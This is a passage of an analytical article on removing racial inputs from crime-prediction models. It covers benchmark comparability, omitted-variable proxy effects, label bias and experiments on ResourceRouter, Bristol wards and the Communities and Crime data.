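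Everyone who uses the dataset has the same rows, and one column assigns each community a number from one to ten so that researchers can train and test on the same ten groups. This has made it convenient for experiments that remove race. It is less useful as a guide to policing, because each row is a whole community rather than a neighbourhood, the figures are from the 1990s, and 1,675 of the communities have no data from the police survey. Redmond also had to leave out places with unreliable counts of rape, many of them in the Midwest.

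A dataset on house prices shows how long a racial variable can survive in this way. In 1978 the economists David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld used data on 506 census tracts around Boston to estimate what people would pay for cleaner air. Teachers of machine learning later adopted the data as a standard exercise in predicting house prices. One of the inputs, called B, was

B = 1000 × (Black share of the town's population − 0.63)².

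B is 397 for a town with no Black residents, falls to zero for a town that is 63% Black and rises to 137 at 100%. Harrison and Rubinfeld reasoned that white buyers' prejudice would lower prices as the Black share rose from a low level, and that discrimination in the housing market would raise prices again where the share was very high. A student who only loaded the data would not see this reasoning and could not always work out the original percentage, since a B of 137 can mean that a town is 100% Black or 26% Black.

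The maintainers of scikit-learn, the software library that Kadar and Pletikosa used for their models, announced in 2021 that they would remove the Boston dataset, and did so in 2022. They objected to the variable B and to the assumption behind it, that racial self-segregation raised house prices. They recommended housing data from California and from Ames, Iowa, as replacements, and explained how anyone who wanted to study the original's ethical problems could download it.

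If the maintainers had deleted only B, users could have kept comparing scores for the same tracts and prices. A score on the California data cannot be compared with an old Boston score. The maintainers evidently accepted that loss, at least for a teaching exercise.

### What has to match

Two published scores are comparable only if both models predicted the same outcome for the same places and the researchers divided and scored the data in the same way. Crime-prediction studies rarely meet these conditions. The table summarizes three of the studies described above.

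| | Chicago, 2016 | New York, 2018 | Four cities, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Communities | Census tracts | Block groups, smaller than tracts |
| Outcome | Crime rate | Logarithm of the crime count | Crime count |
| Theft | Not separated in the headline result | Includes grand larceny | Leaves out larceny, except vehicle theft |
| Headline score | Cut in prediction error | R² on unseen tracts | R² on the data used to fit the model |
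| Racial inputs | Percent Black, ethnic diversity | Percent Black, percent Hispanic, diversity | Ethnic diversity |

The four-city study reports an R² of 0.70 for Boston without percent Black, and the New York study reports 0.65 with it. This difference does not show that percent Black is useless for prediction, because only the New York score is for places left out of the model's training data. The studies also predicted different crimes. Grand larceny was the most common of the five felonies in New York, and the four-city study excluded such thefts.

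Even studies of one city can be hard to compare. In *Improving Crime Count Forecasts Using Twitter and Taxi Data*, Vomfell, Härdle and Lessmann (2020) also studied New York and found that taxi, Twitter and Foursquare data improved predictions of property crime by 19% over demographic data alone. They used six months of crime records and a different measure of improvement, so their 19% cannot be converted into Kadar and Pletikosa's rise in R² from 0.18 to 0.59 for grand larceny.

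The New York results depended heavily on how the models were tested. With census data alone, the best R² for total crime was 0.35 on unseen tracts and 0.82 on the following year, when the tracts were already in the training data. That difference of 0.47 is larger than the 0.30 that Kadar and Pletikosa gained on unseen tracts by adding 77 more features. The algorithm and the year also affected the scores. In the test on the following year, one algorithm scored 0.82 with the census features and another scored 0.64. On unseen tracts, the best score with all features was 0.65 for 2015 and 0.59 for 2014.

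Studies also differ in which places they include. *Leveraging Mobility Flows from Location Technology Platforms to Test Crime Pattern Theory* (2020), a later study of San Francisco, Philadelphia and Chicago by Kadar and other colleagues, dropped tracts with fewer than 100 residents. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), a study of how language models judge the safety of neighbourhoods, left out areas of Los Angeles with fewer than 500, because a crime rate per resident means little where hardly anyone lives. Either rule would have removed parks and airports from the New York data. Mobility data helped most in places that included these, so its benefit would probably have looked smaller.

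R² also depends on how much crime varies from place to place. In New York, the best models for assault and vehicle theft had almost the same average error on unseen tracts, 0.60 and 0.58 on the logarithmic scale, but R² was 0.58 for assault and 0.19 for vehicle theft. The number of assaults varies more from tract to tract, so the same error leaves a smaller share of the variation unexplained.

Kadar and Pletikosa label their errors as mean squared errors, but the figures for unseen tracts fit the R² values only if they are the square roots of those errors. R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the outcome's variance, so an error of 0.57 with an R² of 0.35 for total crime would imply a variance of 0.88, while an error of 0.42 with an R² of 0.65 would imply 1.20 for the same tracts. Squaring the errors first gives a variance of about 0.50 in both cases. The figures for the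 following year seem to be correctly labelled. Comparing the two sets of errors directly would therefore greatly exaggerate how much harder it is to predict crime in unseen tracts than in the following year.

### When the inputs have to match

The list of inputs is not one of these conditions. A shared benchmark is meant to show which inputs and methods predict best, so researchers have to be free to vary them. If two people use Redmond's data with the same ten groups, but only one includes the racial columns, the difference between their scores is informative, especially if they use the same algorithm. A difference between scores from Chicago and New York could come from almost anything, even if the inputs were identical.

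Researchers such as Kadar and Pletikosa want to know how much a new source of data adds to what earlier models already had, and this is the one comparison for which the inputs matter. Suppose that taxi rides in a city partly reflect the racial make-up of its neighbourhoods. Taxi data would then add more to a model without race than to a model with it. The R² scores below are invented.

| | Without taxi data | With taxi data |
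|---|---|---|
| With race | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Without race | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Taxi data add 0.10 to the model with race and 0.13 to the model without it. If earlier researchers had tested mobile phone data against a baseline that included race, the fair comparison would be with the 0.10. A researcher who dropped race and published only the 0.13 would make taxi data look better than they are. The comparability argument is sound to that extent, provided that the data, the test and the measure also match.

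Comparability with earlier research is a reason to train one pair of models with race, but not a reason to leave out the pair without it. A researcher can publish all four scores and still compare the top row with earlier work. The bottom row gives a police department the accuracy it could expect without racial inputs. Removing race lowers accuracy by only 0.01 when the model includes the taxi data (right-hand column), compared with 0.04 when it doesn't (left-hand column).

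Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance variation. In New York, the R² of the best assault model had a standard deviation of 0.06 across the five groups of test tracts. A researcher who tested the two versions on different tracts could easily find a gap of 0.05 in either direction by chance. Researchers need to test both versions on the same tracts so that they can compare the results group by group.

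## What the mathematics says about removing a racial feature

A model can lose little accuracy without percent Black because its remaining inputs carry much of the same racial information. In that case, the forecasts and their racial pattern hardly change. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that race played little part in the forecasts. A simple regression makes it possible to calculate how removing percent Black affects both accuracy and the racial pattern.

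### How the other inputs make up for race

Suppose that in an invented city, the crime that police record in each tract follows

y = 0.5D + 0.2R + noise,

where D is disadvantage, R is the share of residents who are Black, and the noise is unrelated to either. Recorded crime, D and R are all standardized, so 0 means an average tract and 1 means a tract one standard deviation above average. D and R have a correlation of 0.7. With enough data, a regression that includes both inputs finds the weights 0.5 and 0.2. Its R² is 0.5² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.43.

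Now a developer deletes R and retrains the model. Because the correlation is 0.7, R can be written as 0.7D + v, where v is the part of the racial share that disadvantage does not predict. Putting this into the first equation gives

y = (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7)D + (0.2v + noise).

Everything in the last bracket is unrelated to D, so it acts as noise in the regression, and D gets a weight of 0.64. R² falls only to 0.64², or 0.41.

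The general rule is known as the omitted-variable formula:

weight on D without R = weight on D with R + weight on R × (covariance of D and R ÷ variance of D).

The added term is zero only if R has no weight in the full model or is uncorrelated with D. Žliobaitė (2017) points out in *Fairness-aware machine learning* that more data will not shrink the term.

Suppose the average tract has 100 recorded crimes, with a standard deviation of 50. Two tracts are equally disadvantaged (D = 1), but one is mostly Black (R = 1.5) and the other mostly white (R = −0.5). The full model predicts 140 crimes in the first and 120 in the second. The race-blind model predicts 132 in both, the same number the full model would predict for a tract with D = 1 and the racial make-up typical of such tracts. Both race-blind forecasts therefore still include the extra recorded crime associated with that make-up.

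The covariance between the forecasts and R measures how much of the racial pattern remains. Because R is standardized, the covariance equals the average rise in the forecast for each one-standard-deviation rise in R. It is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.55 for the full model, the same as for recorded crime, and 0.64 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45 for the race-blind model. Removing race therefore leaves about four-fifths of the racial pattern in the forecasts.

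The loss of accuracy and the change in the racial pattern are closely linked. Removing R lowers R² by 0.2² × (1 − 0.7²), or 0.02, and lowers the covariance by 0.2 × (1 − 0.7²), or 0.10. Both reductions contain the factor 1 − 0.7², the share of the variation in R that D does not account for. If the correlation between D and R were 0.9, the reductions would be only 0.008 and 0.04. So when removing race barely lowers accuracy, the reason may be that the predictions have barely changed.

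Real models have many non-racial inputs, so the effect of removing R depends on how well all of them together predict it. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) examined a regression trained on the Communities and Crime data. The strongest association between race and any single input was 0.73, but a combination of 58 of the 90 inputs formed a proxy with an association of at least 0.85.

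The omitted-variable formula is algebra, so it holds for any ordinary least-squares regression, whatever causes crime. The 0.5 can be interpreted as the contribution of disadvantage itself only if the relationship is roughly a straight line and D measures disadvantage well.

The formula does not apply to decision trees, which have no weights, but removing R has the same effect on them. Without R, a flexible model learns the average crime of tracts that are alike on the remaining inputs, and that average reflects the racial make-up such tracts usually have.

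### Estimating with race and predicting without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove proxy effects without discarding every input correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, developed it for decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. The developer trains the model with race included, so that the weights on the other inputs are free of proxy effects. The model then makes predictions using the same value for race for everyone, usually the average.

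In the invented city, this constant-race model keeps D's original weight of 0.5 and sets R to 0 for every tract. It predicts 125 crimes in each of the two poor tracts, compared with 132 from the race-blind model. The covariance of its forecasts with R is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. Its R² is 0.39, slightly below the race-blind model's 0.41, because the best weight for predicting recorded crime from D alone is 0.64.

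Almost two-thirds of the original racial pattern remains, because Black residents of this city live in more disadvantaged tracts. Yang and Dobbie count only the direct and proxy effects of race as unwarranted, so this remainder is acceptable on their definition. Someone who thinks the remaining inputs reflect discrimination may disagree. For instance, if biased policing has inflated the criminal records of Black defendants, a model that uses those records will overstate their risk even with race held constant. Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic way to correct for this, other than finding better-measured inputs. Place-based models that use past recorded crime have the same problem.

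The paper's invented example has 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Of the Black defendants, 80% have a criminal record, compared with 30% of the white defendants. With race in the model, the average predicted risk of missing a court date is 60 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Dropping race cuts the gap to 35 points, and the more careful method of holding race constant cuts it to 27. In this example, dropping race achieves about three-quarters of the reduction that holding it constant does.

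Žliobaitė recommends the same method but is more critical of simple removal, which she says is likely to amplify discrimination. In her example of ten workers, pay is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. A regression without ethnicity estimates pay as 602 plus 128 per year of education. This overstates the value of education, which hurts immigrants because they average four years of it, against 6.6 for natives. But the gap in average pay is 760 in the data, 333 in the forecasts without ethnicity and 260 with ethnicity held constant. Removing ethnicity therefore cuts the gap by more than half, and her claim that it amplifies discrimination is right only in comparison with the constant-ethnicity model.

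Yang and Dobbie also suggest training the model only on white people and applying it to everyone. This would prevent biased policing of minorities from distorting the weights, although such policing could still distort the inputs. For places, this would mean training on mostly white tracts. In a city like Chicago, none of the poorest neighbourhoods are mostly white, so the model would have little basis for predicting crime in the poorest Black neighbourhoods.

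A more drastic option is to remove every input correlated with race. In the invented city, that would also remove D and leave the model nothing to predict with. Yang and Dobbie think a real court would face much the same problem, because nearly every input is correlated with race.

#### When the ranking of places changes

If the police department in the invented city patrolled the ten tracts with the highest forecasts, it would patrol the same ten under the race-blind and constant-race models, because both rank tracts by disadvantage alone. Both models' forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with R. The constant-race forecasts have a lower covariance with R only because they are closer to the average. This smaller spread would matter if the department assigned officers in proportion to predicted crime.

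The race-blind and constant-race models can rank tracts differently once there is another non-racial input. Suppose that the number of bars, B, also predicts crime, with a weight of 0.3, and is unrelated to D and R. One tract is disadvantaged but has an average number of bars (D = 1, B = 0), and another has average disadvantage but many bars (D = 0, B = 2). The race-blind model scores the first tract 0.64 and the second 0.60. The constant-race model scores them 0.50 and 0.60, which reverses their order. In general, removing race gives too much weight to the inputs most closely tied to it, relative to the others.

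#### Where the method breaks down

The change in an input's weight when race is added to the model can also show whether the input is acting as a proxy for race. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats such a change as direct evidence that it is. In the invented city, adding R lowers the weight on D by 0.14, and all of that drop is a proxy effect.

The test is less reliable when inputs are nearly interchangeable or when the training method penalizes large weights, as many do. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) gives the example of two inputs that are identical to each other and to the outcome. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, may give each input a weight of 0.5 when both are present and a weight of 1 when only one is. An auditor would conclude that one input was a proxy for the other, but which one would depend on which she tested first. The lasso, another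 such method, might give one of them a weight of zero, more or less arbitrarily.

Developers can train a tree-based model with percent Black and then enter the same value for every tract, but this is not guaranteed to remove the proxy effects. Any tree that split on poverty instead of percent Black keeps that split. The model may also have to predict crime for combinations it has never seen, such as a very poor tract with an average Black share.

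### When recorded crime is the wrong target

All the R² values so far measure how well the models predict recorded crime. Suppose that the 0.2R term exists only because police patrol Black tracts more heavily and therefore record more of the crime there. True crime then follows 0.5D plus noise. The full model's forecast is off by 0.2R, which adds 0.2², or 0.04, to its average squared error against true crime. The race-blind model is off by 0.14D, which adds about 0.02, and the constant-race model has no such error. A test on police records would rank the full model first and the constant-race model last, the reverse of their accuracy on true crime.

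Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a general result about such cases. Applied to crime, it is

full model's squared error − race-blind model's squared error = accuracy gained on recorded crime − 2 × (covariance of the full model's forecasts with true crime, among tracts alike on the other inputs).

The errors on the left are measured against true crime, and the gain on the right is the reduction in squared error from adding R when the target is recorded crime. In the invented city, the gain is 0.02. The covariance is zero because true crime is unrelated to R among tracts with the same D. The full model therefore does worse by 0.02.

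The rule is simpler when the forecast is linear in the feature. Leaving the feature out makes forecasts of true crime more accurate if, among places that are alike on every other input, the feature is correlated with recorded crime in one direction and with true crime in the other, or is not correlated with true crime at all. The proof assumes that both models have learned the true averages in the recorded data, so it does not cover errors from having too few tracts.

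The rule guarantees that removal helps when its condition holds, but removal can also help when the condition fails. The next table shows how much squared error each model adds to that of the best possible forecast. The invented city's police records stay the same throughout, and only the weight that R would have in a regression on true crime varies.

| R's weight for true crime | Full model | Race-blind model | Constant-race model |
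|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the recorded weight is all enforcement) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.1 (half is enforcement) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 (none is enforcement) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 (victims in Black tracts report less) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In the third row, R stands in for real causes of crime that the model does not measure, such as deprivation handed down over generations, so removing it loses useful information. In the fourth row, which is hypothetical, victims in Black tracts report fewer of the crimes they suffer, so police records understate crime there. Every model then underestimates crime in Black tracts, and removing R makes this worse. If police use forecasts to decide whom to protect, the residents of those tracts are harmed most. But if reporting were so low that R had a negative weight for recorded crime and a positive one for true crime, removing R would help again.

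The second row is the break-even point. If less than half of R's recorded weight reflects real differences in crime, the constant-race model is best and the full model is worst, and if more than half does, the order is reversed. The race-blind model falls between them in both cases. It is therefore a reasonable hedge for a department that doesn't know which case applies, but a department that does know would do better with one of the other two.

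All four cities have identical police records, so a department could not work out which row it was in by testing on those records. It would need outside evidence, such as a survey of residents about crimes they did not report. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for at least a small sample or, failing that, simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions.

The table also rests on the assumption that enforcement and reporting vary with race but not with disadvantage. If police record more crime in poor tracts whatever the residents' race, the weight of 0.5 on D is inflated too, and none of the three models corrects that.

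#### Models that include past crime

Many police models use past recorded crime as an input, which can strengthen the case for removing race. To explain why, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, since fewer offences lead to the same record there. If neighbourhood itself has little influence on behaviour, the person is less likely to offend in future but may still be more likely to be arrested.

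The same argument applies to places. If two tracts had the same number of recorded burglaries last year but police watched one more closely, that tract probably had fewer actual burglaries. Where police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, percent Black could therefore have opposite signs in the two forecasts, raising the forecast of recorded crime when it should lower the forecast of actual crime.

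Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested how much the assumption about true behaviour matters, using 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated reoffending, varying the relationship between district and offending among people of the same age and arrest record. The model without location predicted simulated offending better when this relationship was negative, and the model with location did better when it was positive enough. Because the offending was simulated, the results do not show which assumption is true of that county.

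They also tested the result in medicine, where hospitals have used predicted spending to choose patients for extra care. Their data, which a previous team had generated to resemble real patient records, included both spending and illness, which is closer to what the hospitals needed to know. When they removed past spending and demographic variables, including race, a model trained to predict spending found more of the seriously ill patients and selected more Black patients. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less was spent on them at a given level of illness, and the spending data understated their needs.

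#### How much bias a race-blind model inherits

Removing race from the model removes only part of the label bias. If the 0.2R term reflects only enforcement, it adds 0.20 to the full model's covariance with R and 0.10 (0.14 × 0.7) to the race-blind model's. About half the distortion remains because D accounts for about half the variation in R (0.7² = 0.49), and more would remain if the model had better proxies for race.

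Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested an extreme case using 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They used a language model to convert the application documents into numbers, then trained a model on those numbers, without gender as an input, using admissions scores they had artificially raised for men. The numbers still revealed applicants' gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. At the largest advantage they tried, the model ranked almost no women in the top fifth of applicants. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used seven datasets, including one on violent crime, and likewise found that proxies combined with label bias could do far more harm than a shortage of training data about a group.

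Islev and colleagues also found a gap that label bias did not cause. Before they added any advantage, changing an application to look male lowered its predicted score by 0.67 points on a scale from 4 to 20. The gap almost disappeared when they used a broader set of inputs, so the likely cause was that the converted documents had left out relevant information correlated with gender. A racial gap in crime forecasts could likewise come from biased records, missing inputs or both. Better inputs would fix the problem of missing information but not necessarily that of biased records.

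### Keeping race and adjusting the decision

In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that blinding a model to race is the wrong way to pursue fairness. They think a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, not how they make it. In their college admissions example, including race made it possible to improve both fairness and the quality of the students admitted.

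Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) proved this argument formally in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. In their model, a planner allocates a limited number of places in a programme to do the most good, giving more weight to benefits for a disadvantaged group. She does best by predicting the benefit from all the available information, including group membership, and then setting a separate cut-off for each group. If she comes to care more about equity, she should change the cut-offs but not the prediction.

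This is because a planner can ignore information she has but cannot recover it once someone has deleted it. If she knows how D and R are related, she can construct either of the other two models from the full model's weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If she also correctly believes that half of R's weight reflects enforcement, she can do better than all three models by forecasting 0.5D + 0.1R, which adds no error in the second row of the table. She could not tell from the race-blind model's 0.64 alone how much of it came from race.

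This argument still holds when the records are biased. Rambachan and colleagues show that the planner should ignore the data only if she thinks the recorded outcome carries no information about the true one. Otherwise, with enough data, she can predict recorded crime as accurately as possible, then use her beliefs about how recorded and true crime are related to convert that prediction into a forecast of true crime.

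Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving some features out, but they compare forecasts that people use as they come out of the model. Rambachan and colleagues assume that someone corrects the forecasts first, so the two results do not contradict each other. A correction based on wrong beliefs can do harm. If a planner subtracts the whole 0.2R as enforcement when all of it reflects real crime, she adds an error of 0.04 that the full model would not have had. Her beliefs about enforcement must also come from a source other than the police records.

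The theorem also requires agreement about what the planner is trying to achieve, which Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge may be missing in criminal justice. A place at college is a benefit, but a patrol may be protection, an intrusion or both. Two planners who use the same forecast and both want to favour Black neighbourhoods could therefore disagree about where to send patrols. The one who sees patrols as protection would send them to those neighbourhoods at a lower predicted risk than elsewhere, while the one who sees them as an intrusion would require a higher risk.

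The theorem assumes that the person who cares about equity also builds the model and makes the decisions, but a police department may buy its software from a company. If the builders or users may discriminate, Rambachan and colleagues recommend that regulators allow any input that helps prediction but require full disclosure of the data, the training method and the decision rule. Their proof for this case assumes that the groups have the same average outcome once other characteristics are taken into account. In the invented city, that would mean R had no weight for true crime, as in the first row of the table.

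Separate cut-offs also require the department to use race openly when it sends out patrols, which the law may not permit. A department that cannot do this may still be able to train with race and hold it constant, which Yang and Dobbie defend on legal grounds. If it can do neither, it must choose between the full and race-blind models. Which of these predicts true crime more accurately depends on whether more or less than half of R's recorded weight is real.

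## Experiments that removed racial features or their proxies

A full test of what percent Black contributes to a crime model would compare the accuracy and racial pattern of the forecasts with and without that variable. Experiments on a commercial patrol system, on crime in Bristol and on the Communities and Crime data each make part of this comparison, but none removes only the racial inputs from a model of census tracts.

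### Cutting proxies from a patrol system

Einarsson and colleagues experimented on ResourceRouter, which divides a city into 250-metre square cells and estimates the risk of a given crime in each cell during each police shift. The model combines many decision trees and uses about 150 features. Dozens describe past crimes in and around the cell. Others cover the weather, the calendar, the terrain, distances to places such as banks and motorways, and census data on income and housing. The experiments covered four police agencies in the West, Midwest, Southeast and Northeast of the United States. Between 5% and 23% of residents in their cities were Black, and between 6% and 53% were Hispanic.

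None of the models in the experiment used race as an input. The researchers had four racial measures for each cell (the Black, Hispanic, white and non-white shares), but their published code deletes these before training the first model and uses them only to check the other features. The experiment therefore compares two race-blind models, one of which also lacks some proxies, so it cannot show how much the Black share would have added.

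The researchers ran the following procedure separately for each racial measure.

1. Train the model on all the features and record each feature's gain, which is its share of the total improvement in fit produced by the splits in the trees.
2. Calculate how strongly each feature is correlated with the racial measure.
3. Delete every feature that has a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, and a gain below 0.1. Retrain the model.
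4. Give each remaining feature a score that rises with its gain and its correlation. Delete any feature whose score exceeds a chosen tolerance, and retrain.
5. Repeat step 4 until no feature exceeds the tolerance, the AUC falls by more than 10%, or the model has been through five rounds.

Step 3 removes features that matter little now but could become important once others are removed. According to the paper's methods section, this step removes features with a gain *above* 0.1, but the code removes those below 0.1, as does the procedure described earlier in the paper. The gains of the 150 features sum to 1, so few can exceed 0.1, and the two versions would remove very different sets.

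The score in step 4 is

score = [ln(2 + 10gc + 20gc³) − 0.69] ÷ 2,

where g is the gain and c is the correlation. A feature with a gain of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.4 scores about 0.12. That is above the strictest tolerance the researchers used, 0.05, but below the other two, 0.15 and 0.3.

The published code has a flaw at this step. It keeps the correlation's sign in the formula, so a feature with a correlation of −0.4 scores about −0.15 and is never deleted, however important it is. For example, if median income falls as the non-white share rises, a model checked against the non-white share could keep relying on median income. The results suggest that the researchers ran the code this way. The white and non-white shares are nearly mirror images, so checking against either should lead to much the same deletions. However, for gunfire in the Midwestern city, the check against the non-white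 share went through five rounds of step 4, while the check against the white share stopped before the first.

#### What happened to accuracy

Einarsson and colleagues tested each model on the last six months of data, which they had held back from training. They report 24 combinations of city, crime and tolerance, although their tables list 23. They repeated most combinations ten times. Their total of 2,804 training runs is inflated because they counted each of 218 original models four times, once for each racial measure.

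The table gives the average AUC for five of the cases that went through several rounds, all at the strictest tolerance.

| City, crime and racial measure | All features | After step 3 | Lowest average | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, robbery, Black share | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.861 | 0.908 |
| Midwest, gunfire, Black share | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Southeast, violent crime, Black share | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
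| Northeast, burglary, Hispanic share | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| Northeast, vehicle theft, Hispanic share | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.871 |

Apart from robbery in the Western city, no average moved by more than about 0.013. The fall for burglary in the Northeastern city is larger than the variation between repetitions would explain, but small. At its worst, the model misordered about one more pair in every 90. The robbery results are too noisy to interpret because that model had only six repetitions, and the lowest and last figures each come from a single run.

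The word "not" is probably missing from the paper's statement that eliminating the racially correlated features "did significantly degrade" performance. The abstract, the tables and the next sentence all contradict the statement as printed.

The repetitions show how much the results vary when the same model is retrained, but not how much they would vary in another six months or another city. Two of the five authors, Simen Oestmo and Lester Wollman, work for SoundThinking, which sells ResourceRouter and would benefit from evidence that it can remove proxies with little loss of accuracy. The paper includes detailed results and code, which let an outsider find the problem with the signs. But nobody outside the company could rerun the experiment from the paper alone, because the police data are not public and the agencies are anonymous.

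#### Which features went

The three features most often flagged as correlated with race were the poverty rate, the share of homes that were rented and median household income. The product that police were using included the last two but not the poverty rate. Einarsson and colleagues added the poverty rate and eight other census features to their experimental model to give their method more to find. The effect of removing the poverty rate from that model is therefore weak evidence about the product police used.

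Some of the other flagged features are harder to recognise as proxies. Distance to a motorway exceeded the 0.5 threshold for the Black share in six models, and the cell's east–west position exceeded it for the non-white share in seven. The features above the threshold differed from city to city, and Einarsson and colleagues conclude that developers probably cannot list them in advance.

The procedure also checks features one at a time, so it can miss combinations that act as proxies for race. A cell's east–west and north–south positions might each correlate only modestly with race, but together they identify the neighbourhood, and a decision tree can easily combine them.

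#### Where the patrols would have gone

Einarsson and colleagues chose demographic parity as their standard of fairness but did not measure it. They had the forecasts and population data needed to compare the racial make-up of the highest-risk cells before and after the deletions, but instead took the reduced role of racially correlated features as a sign that the model was less biased.

AUC does not show which cells would be patrolled, because most of the cells it compares would never rank high enough to receive a patrol. Two models with an AUC of 0.87 might have the same ten cells at the top of their rankings or ten different ones.

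The researchers acknowledge that the model may have kept its accuracy because it was still sending patrols to the same places, in the same racially unequal pattern. Calls for service, which ResourceRouter uses as its record of crime, might contain the same information as the deleted features. This is plausible because dozens of features based on past crime remained in the model. In one model of vehicle theft, the previous year's thefts had a correlation of 0.5 or more with the Hispanic share.

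Removing the crime history as well would not necessarily be an improvement. Einarsson and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to delete crime data merely because they correlate with race if independent evidence shows that some groups are concentrated in high-crime areas. Calls for service do not provide that evidence on their own because, as the researchers point out, people's willingness to call depends partly on their trust in the police.

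### Bristol without race or religion

In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared crime models with and without racial inputs, but they removed data on religion at the same time. They used public data on the 34 wards of Bristol, England, to predict the yearly rate of each type of crime per 1,000 residents. Their other inputs described jobs, youth offending, school absence and pupils who were disadvantaged or eligible for free school meals.

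Bo and colleagues' four main models had an R² of about 0.9 with all the inputs. Their tables do not give the R² without race and religion, so we cannot tell how much these inputs added to accuracy. The experiment does show how removing them affected fairness, defined as equal average error in different kinds of ward. For each group, they split the wards at the midpoint between the group's lowest and highest share of residents, then compared the average error in the two sets of wards. The table gives the difference for a neural network, in crimes per 1,000 residents.

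| Wards divided by share of residents who were | Error gap with race and religion | Error gap without |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.52 | 0.64 |
| Caribbean | 7.11 | 5.01 |
| Indian | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.72 | 2.67 |
| African | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Chinese | 13.43 | 13.50 |

Bo and colleagues call these changes slight and conclude that unfairness persists because the data on pupils and jobs indirectly reflect race and religion. The Chinese and Middle Eastern gaps did change only slightly, but the gap between wards with high and low white shares shrank by three-quarters. Bo and colleagues also test four standard methods of reducing such gaps, including duplicating data from the less common kind of ward, and count a method as effective if it shrinks a gap by more than 25%. By that criterion, deleting race and religion was effective for five of the 12 racial and religious groups, but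 for none of the four groups for which they tabulate the other methods' results, so the figures do not show that deletion works better than those methods.

These experiments also do not show that deletion works reliably. The same kind of model, with all its inputs and the same type of data split, has a Middle Eastern gap of 2.72 in one table and 5.01 in another, an unexplained difference larger than any change in the table above.

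The largest gap may have little to do with Chinese residents. In most wards, under 1% of residents were Chinese, but in Central ward 7.6% were. Dividing the wards at the midpoint would put Central in the "high" group with few or no other wards. City centres attract shoppers and drinkers who live elsewhere, so their crime rates per resident are often unusually high and hard to predict, and removing data on race would not fix that.

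An error gap also doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates crime in wards with many Caribbean residents. Overestimates may lead police to patrol those wards too heavily, while underestimates may leave victims there with too little protection. The results in the table also come from randomly divided data, so the training and test sets both contain records from the same ward for different years and crimes. A model could therefore identify a ward from its job figures and repeat its usual crime rates, much like the New York models that predicted the following year.

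### Communities and Crime without the racial columns

In *Demonstrating Rosa*, Wilkinson and Čevora (2020) removed the racial columns from the Communities and Crime data, along with 22 columns with a lot of missing data, and trained a linear regression to predict each community's rate of violent crime. To see what this race-blind model predicted for places with many Black residents, they compared the quarter of communities with the highest Black share with the other three-quarters. The crime rates in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

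| | Recorded crime | Race-blind model | Model after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the highest Black share | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Other communities | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Gap | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| R² | | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Wilkinson and Čevora's model had no racial inputs but still forecast a slightly larger racial gap than the one in the police records. They did not report a model that included the racial columns, so their results do not show how much removing those columns changed the gap or the accuracy.

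The exaggeration is small and comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, adding race back could have narrowed the gap. A regression with an indicator for the quarter with the highest Black share would match that group's average in its training data, which would probably have lowered the forecast from 0.51 towards 0.49. Whether deleting a racial input raises or lowers the predictions for Black communities depends on the weight race would have had alongside the other inputs.

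The last column shows the effect of Rosa, a tool that alters a whole dataset to remove information about race. The gap fell by nearly half, but R² fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Wilkinson and Čevora worked for illumr, the company that makes Rosa, and they argue that the fall in R² is hard to interpret because the police records are biased. That is true, but the smaller gap is hard to interpret for the same reason. If some of the recorded gap was real, Rosa made the forecasts worse for communities that suffered more violence.

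They also divided each gap by the spread within the two groups. The result was 1.53 for recorded crime and 2.40 for the race-blind forecasts, and they took the increase as evidence that the model was more biased than its data. Most of the increase occurs because forecasts vary less than the outcomes they predict. The unadjusted gap grew only from 0.33 to 0.36.

Another of their examples shows how removing racial information can hurt the people it is meant to help. They predicted economic need in New York schools, again without race as an input. Average need was 0.76 in schools they classed as majority Black and 0.42 in majority-white schools, and the model predicted 0.75 and 0.44. After they applied Rosa, the predictions were 0.69 and 0.57. A charity distributing money by the altered predictions would underestimate need in the majority-Black schools and greatly overestimate it in the majority-white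 schools. The same problem can arise with police patrols when residents want protection, although police records measure crime less directly than pupils' eligibility for assistance measures poverty.

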